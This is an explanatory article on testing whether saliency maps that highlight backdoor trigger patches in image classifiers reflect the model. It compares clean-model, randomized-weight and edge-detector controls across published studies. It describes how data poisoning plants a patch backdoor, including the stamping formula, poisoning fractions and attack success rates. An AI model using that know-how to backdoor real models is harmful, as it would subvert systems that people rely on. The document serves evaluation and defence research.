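# Clean-model and randomized-weight controls for saliency maps that highlight backdoor triggers

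## Backdoors, saliency maps and what a highlighted trigger could mean

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model, usually by tampering with its training data, so that it gives a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern appears in the input. In an image classifier, the pattern is often a small patch, such as a coloured square in one corner. The classifier works normally without the patch, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the model's output. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image.

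A backdoored classifier is one of the few cases where researchers know in advance which pixels should matter, because they added those pixels themselves. They draw saliency maps of backdoored models to test the saliency methods or to look for backdoors, and many of these maps highlight the trigger patch. A highlighted patch doesn't prove that the map reflects the model, because almost any image-processing procedure will pick out a bright square on a photograph.

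Two controls help to interpret a highlighted trigger. Both recompute the saliency map for the same triggered image using a different model. The first uses a clean model, which has the same architecture and task as the backdoored model but was trained without poisoned examples. The second uses a randomized model, which has the same architecture but random numbers in place of some or all of the learned weights (the parameters that training adjusts).

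### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) develops the patch attack for a user who outsources training. The user specifies the architecture, receives trained weights, and checks their accuracy on held-out images. The attacker therefore can't add a separate trigger detector to the network, and has to fit the backdoor into the weights of the specified architecture.

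Data poisoning gets it there. The attacker picks a random fraction of the training images, stamps the patch on copies of them, changes the labels of the copies to the answer the attacker wants, and trains the network on the mixture. Nothing else about the training needs to be unusual, since a network that fits the poisoned examples has to learn what the patch goes with. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the stamping step as

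$$x' = (1 - M)\,x + M\Delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ holds the colours of the patch, $M$ is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where $M$ is 1 the pixel takes its value from $\Delta$, and where $M$ is 0 it stays as it was. For a 20×20 square in the bottom right corner, $M$ contains 400 ones and is zero everywhere else. Values in between give a see-through patch.

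The trigger is the pattern that activates the backdoor, and the trigger mask is the set of pixels it occupies. The target class is the class that the backdoored model outputs when the trigger is present. To test the backdoor, one stamps the trigger on test images from other classes and measures the share that the model assigns to the target class. This share is the attack success rate, which Lin and colleagues call the "misclassification rate".

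For an attacker, a useful backdoor combines a high attack success rate with normal accuracy on clean images, and Gu and colleagues achieved both. In one of their attacks on handwritten digits, a trigger of a few bright pixels in a corner was meant to make the network classify each digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. A training set with 10% triggered images was enough for the attack to succeed. On American traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the network classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

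### The saliency methods

A saliency method takes a model and an image and returns one score per pixel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that these scores have no unique solution, because a single prediction must be divided among as many unknown scores as there are input values. Methods therefore use different rules to assign the scores, and they can disagree about the same model and image. Eight of these methods recur in the work on backdoors. Below, $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$. On a triggered image, $c$ is normally the target class.

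The oldest of the eight is the **gradient**, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned into a per-pixel map:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A pixel's saliency is high if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot. For a colour image, the saliency is the largest absolute value of the gradient across the pixel's three colour channels. The motivation comes from linear models, where the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the weights give each pixel's importance. Near any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

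The approximation can be badly wrong when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ matters. But the function is flat above 1, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. A strong backdoor could plausibly behave like this, with so much evidence for the target class that slightly changing one trigger pixel barely changes the score.

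**Gradient times input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, $x \odot \partial S_c/\partial x$, so a pixel with value zero always scores zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) lists it among the remedies for gradient saturation.

**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the flat region by following the whole path up to it. It starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all black, fades gradually to the real image, and adds up the gradients on the way:

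$$E_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The resulting pixel scores sum exactly to the change in the class score between the black image and the real one. In practice, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral. With a black baseline, the factor in front is zero for a black trigger pixel, so that pixel scores exactly zero however much the backdoor depends on it.

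**Guided backpropagation** alters the gradient calculation itself. That calculation runs backwards through the network, and at each ReLU an ordinary gradient passes only where the unit's input was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block it wherever the backward signal is negative. With $X_n$ for the unit's input and $R$ for the backward signal,

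$$R_n = R_{n+1}\cdot \mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)\cdot \mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)$$

The guided backpropagation map keeps only the routes along which the signal stays positive at every ReLU, and it is much crisper than the plain gradient. It is no longer a gradient, though, and Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version". More worrying, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. If this also holds for a triggered image, the map for the target class would look much like the map for the image's true class.

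Their own method, **Grad-CAM**, works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned feature is present. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per feature, then adds the grids up with those weights and drops negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

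Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The map shows roughly where the features that favour the class are active. It is coarse: for the VGG network it has 14×14 cells, so each cell covers 16×16 pixels of a 224×224 image, and a 20×20 trigger is barely wider than one cell. **Guided Grad-CAM** enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map. This keeps the fine detail of guided backpropagation only in the regions that Grad-CAM highlights.

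The remaining two methods need no access to the network's internals. **Occlusion**, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), slides a blank window over the image and records the drop in the class score at each position, $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{covered}})$. A region counts as important if covering it lowers the score.

**LIME** (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) hides several regions at a time. A standard segmentation algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out and runs the model on each copy. It fits a weighted sum with only a few non-zero terms to predict the class score from which superpixels are visible. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weight of each superpixel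 is its score. The segmentation depends only on the image, so a square of uniform colour may well become its own superpixel regardless of the model.

### Three explanations for a marked patch

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a backdoored model classifies any photograph with a yellow square as "tench", a kind of fish. When they stamp the square on a picture of a harvester, the saliency map highlights the hay but not the square. They count this as a failure of the saliency method because, they argue, a good method should reveal the trigger that caused the wrong answer.

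It seems fair to expect a good saliency map to mark the trigger, but marking the trigger doesn't prove that a map is good, because the trigger square can be highlighted for at least three reasons.

The saliency method may mark any conspicuous patch, on any network. A yellow square on hay has four sharp edges and a colour unlike its surroundings, so a method that mostly traces contrast would mark it whatever the weights were. This is plausible because Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps are strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which involves no model.

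Another possibility is that any trained network of this kind reacts to the patch, in which case the map would be faithful to the network but have nothing to do with the backdoor. The traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues provide some evidence for such reactions, because they also ran the triggered images through a clean network. Adding the yellow square to the signs lowered its average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 72.6%. A second clean network, retrained for Swedish signs, lost only 2.5 points on average, but its accuracy on warning signs fell from 68.1% to 50.8%. The square may hide something useful on the sign, or its colour may count as evidence for another class, and accuracy figures can't show which. In either case, a faithful map of these networks could highlight the square.

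Finally, the backdoor in this particular model may use the patch, which is the explanation people hope for. Backdoored networks do contain components that a map could pick up. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared dedicated to the trigger in their backdoored digit classifiers. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

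All three explanations predict the same map on the backdoored model. They differ in what they predict for the other two networks:

| Why the patch lights up | Backdoored model | Clean model | Randomized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method marks any conspicuous patch | marked | marked | marked |
| Any trained network of this kind reacts to the patch | marked | marked | not marked |
| This model's backdoor uses the patch | marked | not marked | not marked |

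Randomizing the network's weights tests whether the saliency method alone accounts for the highlight. If the patch is still highlighted afterward, nothing the network learned can be responsible. If the highlight disappears, it depended on the learned weights. The test can't show whether the highlight came from the backdoor or from an ordinary response to a yellow square, because randomization removes both.

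The clean model keeps what normal training teaches and lacks only the backdoor. If the backdoored model's map highlights the patch and the clean model's map does not, neither the method's sensitivity to contrast nor how trained networks ordinarily behave can account for the difference, which leaves the backdoor as the explanation. If the clean model's map also highlights the patch, the result is harder to interpret because it fits the first two rows of the table equally well. The randomized model distinguishes between those two rows.

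Real maps are less clear-cut than the table because more than one explanation can be partly true. For instance, a method may give every sharp-edged patch a moderate score, and the backdoor may raise the trigger's score further. "Marked" is then a matter of degree, so comparing the maps requires a numerical measure of how strongly each one highlights the trigger.

### Trigger recall

Trigger recall is such a number. It comes from BackX, a benchmark for saliency methods by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. To compute it, one ranks the pixels of the map by score, keeps the top $k$%, and counts how much of the trigger is among them:

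$$\text{trigger recall} = \frac{|\,\text{top } k\%\text{ of pixels} \,\cap\, \text{trigger mask}\,|}{|\,\text{trigger mask}\,|}$$

The benchmark then averages this over many images. Several methods give negative as well as positive scores, so before ranking, one has to choose between the signed score and its absolute value. Yang and colleagues show that the two options highlight visibly different regions.

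If every pixel is equally likely to land in the top $k$% of a random map, the map recovers $k$% of the trigger on average. For example, a 20×20 patch covers 0.8% of a 224×224 image (400 of 50,176 pixels), so a random map that keeps the top 0.8% recovers about 3 of the patch's 400 pixels on average. A 40×40 patch covers 3.2% of the same image and a 60×60 patch covers 7.2%, so the trigger recall expected by chance rises to those percentages if $k$ is set to match the size of the patch.

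Setting $k$ equal to the patch's share of the image is convenient because a perfect map then scores 100%. Recall also equals precision (the share of the kept pixels that belong to the trigger), since the map keeps as many pixels as the trigger contains. With a smaller $k$, even a perfect map scores below 100%. With $k$ at 10%, a random map recovers 40 of the 400 trigger pixels on average, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing $k$.

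The chance level is an average, and it assumes that the map doesn't favour any part of the picture. A map that always favoured the middle would score below 0.8% on a trigger in the corner, even if it carried no information about the backdoor. In blurry maps such as Grad-CAM's, the top pixels form one or two blobs that tend to hit the trigger or miss it altogether, so a handful of images gives a poor estimate of the average.

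Trigger recall requires only a saliency map and a trigger mask. The mask depends on the image, not the model, so recall can also be measured on clean and randomized models, where the patch has no special function, and compared directly across all three. Above-chance recall on the backdoored model alone is weak evidence that the map reflects the backdoor. A recall of 40% on the 20×20 patch would be about fifty times chance, but a method that highlights any conspicuous square could reach it on a network that had learned nothing.

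## Scoring maps by overlap with the trigger, and the edge-detector baseline

Lin and colleagues carried out what they believe was the first systematic evaluation of saliency methods using backdoors. They built 36 backdoored classifiers for ImageNet, which contains about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran seven saliency methods on triggered images and measured how well each map matched the trigger. The scores differed a lot between methods. But they compared each map only with the trigger mask. That comparison doesn't show how the same method would have scored on a network without the backdoor, or how a map made without any network would have scored.

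### Thirty-six backdoored models

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) on batches that mixed clean and poisoned images. Eighteen of the resulting models have one target class, and their trigger is a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other eighteen have eight target classes, each with its own trigger, and the triggers within a model differ in colour, shape or texture. The single-target backdoors had attack success rates between 82% and 100%. The eight-target ones were less reliable, and on one AlexNet the shape triggers worked only 36% of the time.

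The seven methods are the gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation. Feature ablation divides the image into a fixed grid and alters one block at a time to see how the class score changes.

To turn a map into something they could score, Lin and colleagues ran the Canny edge detector on it and drew the smallest rectangle that contains every edge it found. Canny is a standard algorithm for finding sharp changes in brightness. Its input here is the saliency map, not the photograph, so the edges are the borders of highlighted regions. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU) of this rectangle, $B'$, and the rectangle around the real trigger, $B$:

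$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}$$

This score is 1 if the two rectangles match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. Another of their scores, the recovering rate, measures whether the rectangle affects the model's prediction. One pastes the original photograph's pixels back into $B'$, runs the model again, and counts how often the prediction returns to the image's true class.

With a 20×20 trigger in the corner, Lin and colleagues got these averages (RR is the recovering rate):

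| Method | VGG-16 IoU | VGG-16 RR | ResNet-50 IoU | ResNet-50 RR | AlexNet IoU | AlexNet RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
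| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

No method scores best on all three networks. On VGG-16, guided backpropagation has the highest IoU at 0.66, followed by the gradient at 0.54 and Grad-CAM at 0.26. On AlexNet, the gradient is best and guided backpropagation falls to 0.39. The two scores can also conflict, most visibly for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, which has the lowest IoU in the table, 0.16, but a perfect recovering rate. Lin and colleagues explain that its rectangle covers the whole trigger. At that IoU, a rectangle enclosing the 20×20 trigger has an area of 2,500 pixels, equal to a 50×50 square.

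The trigger's position and size changed the scores about as much as the choice of method did. With a 60×60 trigger on VGG-16, occlusion's IoU was 0.54 in the corner and 0.10 at random positions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the window's fixed steps, which can't line up with a square that may be anywhere. The gradient's IoU on VGG-16 fell from 0.54 to 0.27 as the corner trigger grew from 20×20 to 60×60, and its recovering rate fell from 0.73 to 0.24. Lin and colleagues found that the maps highlighted only the edges of the larger squares. A method that merely traces contrast would do the same, although VGG-16 itself may rely mostly on the edges.

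LIME had the highest recovering rate on 8 of the 18 single-target models and 14 of the 18 eight-target models, and it often marked the trigger exactly. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger region. Part of that precision comes from the image segmentation when the square happens to form its own superpixel.

Some of these averages seem to come from very few images. Lin and colleagues drew 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, but they explain in the version published in 2021 that they used only those that the model classified correctly without the trigger and as the target class with it. For VGG-16 with randomly placed shape triggers, all seven recovering rates are multiples of a quarter, and for ResNet-50 with the same triggers, they are all multiples of a seventh. This would make sense if only four and seven images, respectively, had met both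 conditions.

Lin and colleagues report no map of a clean or a randomized model in either the 2020 preprint or the 2021 publication. They had clean models, since every backdoored network began as an ordinary pretrained one. They also knew of Adebayo and colleagues' finding, cited in the preprint but not in the published version, that some saliency methods give similar maps for a normally trained network and one trained on shuffled labels.

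Without those maps, an IoU of 0.66 is consistent with all three explanations of a marked patch. The recovering rate doesn't distinguish them either. The patch causes the wrong answer, so pasting the original pixels over it repairs the classification, whatever led the method to put its rectangle there. A procedure that boxed every conspicuous square would have an excellent recovering rate on a backdoored model. The rectangle also inflates the scores of methods that trace outlines, because a map that marks only the trigger's border becomes a full square once Lin and colleagues box it.

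### An edge detector as competitor

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, included a baseline that uses no model. They ran an edge detector on the triggered photograph and scored its output as if it were a saliency map, alongside the real ones. They took the idea from Adebayo and colleagues.

Their triggers are small pictures, namely a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry, each 64×64 pixels on a 224×224 image. The smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog". They planted these backdoors in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and on the ResNet-50 every patch fooled the network on at least 85% of the images it was meant to work on. They then ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a software library, on 100 triggered images. Ten of the methods use gradients and six alter parts of the image. For each map $E$, they computed the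 Pearson correlation with the trigger mask $m$, which is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (E_i - \bar{E})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (E_i - \bar{E})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

The sums run over all pixels, and bars denote averages. A map unrelated to the patch has a correlation near zero. The correlation is 1 only if the map has one constant score on the patch and a lower constant score everywhere else.

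Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient and four methods that alter the image (feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling) beat it modestly on average. Casper and colleagues do not credit integrated gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM with any advantage.

Guided backpropagation had the best IoU on Lin and colleagues' VGG-16 but shows no advantage over an edge detector here. The two results come from different networks and triggers, and they also use different scores. Suppose a map marks only the one-pixel border of a 64×64 patch. Lin and colleagues' rectangle around that border matches the patch exactly, so the IoU is 1. The map's correlation with the mask is only 0.24, because the border has 252 pixels and the other 3,844 pixels in the patch are unmarked.

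The scoring rule also affected the results within Casper and colleagues' own work. An earlier version of the paper measured the average pixel-by-pixel distance between map and mask on the ResNet-50. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but most almost always lost to a blank map. Losing to a blank map is weaker evidence against a method than it may seem, because the patch covers only about 8% of the image. A blank map is therefore wrong on only about 8% of the pixels, while a map with moderate scores all over the photograph picks up small errors everywhere. An edge detector has the same problem, so it is easy to beat under this rule. Correlation ignores the overall level and scale of a map's scores and compares maps by where their scores are high and low.

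Before stamping the patches on the training images, Casper and colleagues varied their colours, added noise and blurred their borders. They blurred the borders to stop the network from simply associating sharp edges with the trigger. A pasted square has four straight, abrupt edges, which photographs seldom contain, and a network could pass every test of the backdoor by detecting those edges and ignoring the smiley. A faithful map would then highlight only the edges, so it would score poorly against a mask of the whole patch and be indistinguishable from a map that traces edges regardless of the model.

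The blur also makes the edge detector a weaker baseline, because it removes the part of the patch that an edge detector finds most easily. The smiley still has contours inside it, but so does the rest of the photograph. This makes it more striking that so many methods failed to clearly outperform the edge detector.

If a method scores no better than the edge detector, its overlap with the trigger is no evidence that the map reflects the model, because the edge detector gets at least as much overlap without using the model. The method may still depend heavily on the model's weights but produce maps that are too noisy, or too spread out over other things the network uses, to match a solid square trigger.

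Beating the edge detector rules out one explanation, that the map is high on the patch because brightness changes sharply there. Many other things could make a method highlight the patch, such as an unusual colour, a high pixel value (for methods that multiply by the input) or a region that forms a neat superpixel. Comparison with a randomized model tests for more of these, and guided backpropagation is one method that fails it. Even occlusion's good result needs to be compared with its result on a clean model, since any trained network might react to the patch. The triggers may also have suited occlusion, because each is a single compact patch of medium size, and Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with small features, large features and sets of features.

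The networks in both studies are convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015, so the rankings may not hold for newer architectures. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), where ASR means attack success rate, does include a clean model. One figure compares gradient maps of triggered images for a clean model, a model with a strong backdoor, and a model whose backdoor had been weakened by further training. The map is bright around the trigger for the strong backdoor and fainter there for the weakened one. An edge detector couldn't produce that difference, because its output doesn't depend on the model.

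### The trigger mask as an answer key

Lin and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both treat the trigger mask as the correct answer, but one of Lin and colleagues' examples suggests that it may not be. For an AlexNet with a small trigger, the gradient map located the trigger almost perfectly. When they replaced the detected pixels with the original ones, the few remaining trigger pixels still caused the wrong classification. If part of the trigger is enough to cause the misclassification, a faithful map might mark only part of it.

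In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) criticize Lin and colleagues for taking absolute values of the gradients for only some methods, cutting every map at the same fixed threshold, and scoring the bounding rectangle instead of the highlighted pixels. Ya and colleagues take absolute values for every method, keep the $M$ highest-scored pixels, where $M$ is the number of trigger pixels, and compare those pixels directly with the mask. Because the two regions are then the same size, the IoU depends only on trigger recall, and a map that recovers a share $r$ of the trigger has an IoU of $r/(2-r)$.

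The corrections change the results drastically. Ya and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. For a 3×3 white square in the corner of the CIFAR-10 images, LIME's IoU was 0.002 with the old scoring and 0.979 with the new. The gradient's IoU fell from 0.306 to 0.212, and the lower score corresponds to about three of the nine trigger pixels. Grad-CAM scored zero, perhaps because its map is too coarse to isolate nine pixels. Ya and colleagues say the fixed threshold distorted the scores the most.

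The reported scores for guided backpropagation may reflect a mistake in the code. They are identical to the plain gradient's scores, to the last printed digit, in every table of IoU values that uses the corrected scoring. The two methods are different, and their results differed under the old scoring.

Ya and colleagues then searched for other patterns that set off the same backdoors. They ran Neural Cleanse 1,000 times on each network. This algorithm starts from a random pattern and adjusts it until the network assigns images that carry it to the target class. They counted a pattern as effective if the network's loss, its error in producing the target class, was less than 1.5 times the loss with the original trigger. All 1,000 patterns met this threshold on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, only 42% of them overlapped the original trigger with an IoU above 0.3, and the shares for two other search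 algorithms were 19% and 10%. On the traffic signs, the shares were between 83% and 90%, with a lower IoU cut-off of 0.18. Ya and colleagues use the term "trigger generalization" for a network's response to many patterns after training on only one.

The choice of trigger pattern also affects the ranking of saliency methods. Ya and colleagues stamped three of the synthesized patterns on test images from each dataset and used the patterns' masks as the ground truth. On CIFAR-10, LIME's IoU fell from at least 0.96 with the original triggers to between 0.07 and 0.31. On the traffic signs, LIME's average rank worsened from 1.25 to 3.00, while feature ablation's improved from 2.75 to 1.33. Superpixels may partly explain LIME's decline, since a white square easily forms a single superpixel and a synthesized pattern may not.

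Ya and colleagues conclude that a low overlap score can reflect a flaw in the evaluation. If the network has learned something looser than "this square in this corner", a faithful map will highlight whatever it did learn and score lower as a result. The synthesized patterns support this only indirectly, because a different pattern can work without revealing which pixels the network uses when the original trigger is present. Some of the patterns may also be unrelated to the backdoor. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that push most images into a chosen class, and Ya and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish these from alternative triggers. Running the search on a clean network would give some idea of how many patterns to discount.

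Their remedy is to plant the backdoor differently, with what they call a generalization-limited backdoor watermark. (A watermark, in this usage, is a backdoor that someone plants for a benign purpose.) Each round of training has two steps. A search first finds a pattern $t'$ that produces the target class while covering no more than 5% of the original trigger $t$. The network then learns to give the target class $y_t$ for images with $t$, and the true class $y$ for images with $t'$:

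$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \lambda_3\, L(f_\theta(x_t),\,y_t) + \lambda_4\, L(f_\theta(x_{t'}),\,y)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the classification loss, and $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are the image stamped with each pattern. Ya and colleagues set both $\lambda$ coefficients to 1.

On CIFAR-10, the number of effective patterns that Neural Cleanse found dropped from 1,000 to 63, and all 63 overlapped the original trigger. On the traffic signs, 428 were left, and all of them overlapped it too. The remedy lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.7% to 78.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% for traffic signs. Ya and colleagues consider this harmless in a network used only to evaluate saliency methods, which seems right as long as the backdoor still works, and its success rate stayed above 90%.

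Ya and colleagues tuned the search separately for each network, so the before-and-after comparison isn't quite like for like. On CIFAR-10, they weighted the penalty on large patterns more than a thousand times as heavily for the watermarked network as for the ordinary one. This favours smaller patterns and makes effective ones harder to find, so it could account for part of the drop.

For the ranking of methods, correcting the scoring turned out to matter more than the remedy. Ya and colleagues' average ranks on CIFAR-10, where 1 is best and 7 worst, were:

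| Method | Old scoring | Corrected scoring | Corrected, synthesized triggers | Corrected, with the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5.25 | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 4.50 | 5.67 | 5.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
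| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

LIME, occlusion and feature ablation are the top three methods with or without the watermark. As a check, Ya and colleagues asked ten people to grade saliency maps of ten traffic-sign images, and the methods' average ranks exactly matched those from the watermarked networks. But people can see the patch and will probably prefer a map that marks it, regardless of why the method marked it.

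The remedy also does little to stop a network from using only part of its trigger. The search penalizes patterns that lie almost entirely outside the original trigger, but for a nine-pixel square, the 5% threshold is less than half a pixel. If the network relies on one corner of the square, a faithful map would highlight that corner and still get a low score.

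## Randomizing the weights: the test and its results

The model parameter randomization test, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues, replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and redraws the saliency map. If the map hardly changes, it held hardly any information about what the network had learned. This is a more direct test than comparing the method with an edge detector, which is only one procedure that uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on ordinary images and networks without backdoors, so using it on a highlighted trigger takes some adaptation.

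### Three ways to randomize

In a model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. In a deep network, the relationship between the weights and the map is too complex to read from a formula, so one has to randomize the weights and check whether the map changes.

Full randomization replaces the parameters of every layer with random values at once. Cascading randomization starts with the output layer, redraws the map, then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until the whole network is random. Single-layer randomization randomizes one layer at a time while all other layers keep their learned values.

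The first step of the cascade randomizes the output layer, so the class scores no longer have anything to do with the classes. The layers below it still contain all their learned features, and a map that stays the same after this step could reflect those features. If the map is still the same after the last step, when every layer is random, it can't reflect anything the network learned. Single-layer randomization shows which layers the map depends on.

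Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, where its five highest-scoring classes include the right one for 93.9% of test images. They randomized it in 17 blocks, replacing each block's filter weights, biases and batch-norm variables (numbers that rescale a layer's outputs). They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, which they trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On the digits, the small networks were 99.2% and 98.7% accurate. The new parameters came from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve without its far tails, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

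### Measuring how much a map changed

Two of the four similarity measures are versions of Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each pixel's score with its rank in the map and compares the ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps and $n$ is the number of pixels. The result is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values. The two versions can disagree. If randomization flipped the sign of a random half of the scores without changing their sizes, the signed correlation would drop to about 0, but the correlation of absolute values would stay at 1 and a heatmap of absolute values would look the same.

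The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps $a$ and $b$ within a small sliding window, here 5×5 pixels, and averages the results over the image:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the mean scores in the window, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

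The fourth measure compares histograms of gradients. It divides each map into cells of 16×16 pixels, counts how often brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates the counts from the two maps. Two maps with similar outlines score high even if their pixels differ. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and the histogram measure only on ImageNet, because both are meant for natural images.

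Comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with maps of random Gaussian noise gave a baseline for "no similarity". All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 between a trained and a random network is therefore well above what unrelated noise would give.

### What changed and what didn't

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps throughout the cascade, on every architecture and dataset tested. Their maps also barely changed when any single layer was randomized. In another example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map for one X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a copy with completely random weights.

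Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognizable in these maps after several blocks of randomization. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the histogram measure all reflected this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the picture stays visible even though the random gradients scramble the signs. The methods therefore pass only if the comparison uses the signs, which most heatmaps of triggered images don't show.

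Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed as high as that of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so it would have failed by SSIM alone. Its SSIM may have stayed high because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and SSIM is exactly 1 wherever both maps are blank. A large blank background can therefore keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region has moved.

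Adebayo and colleagues ran a second test, in which they shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The weights of such a network are learned but encode no real relation between images and classes. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. The guided backpropagation map changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the outline of the digit and changed mainly in sign.

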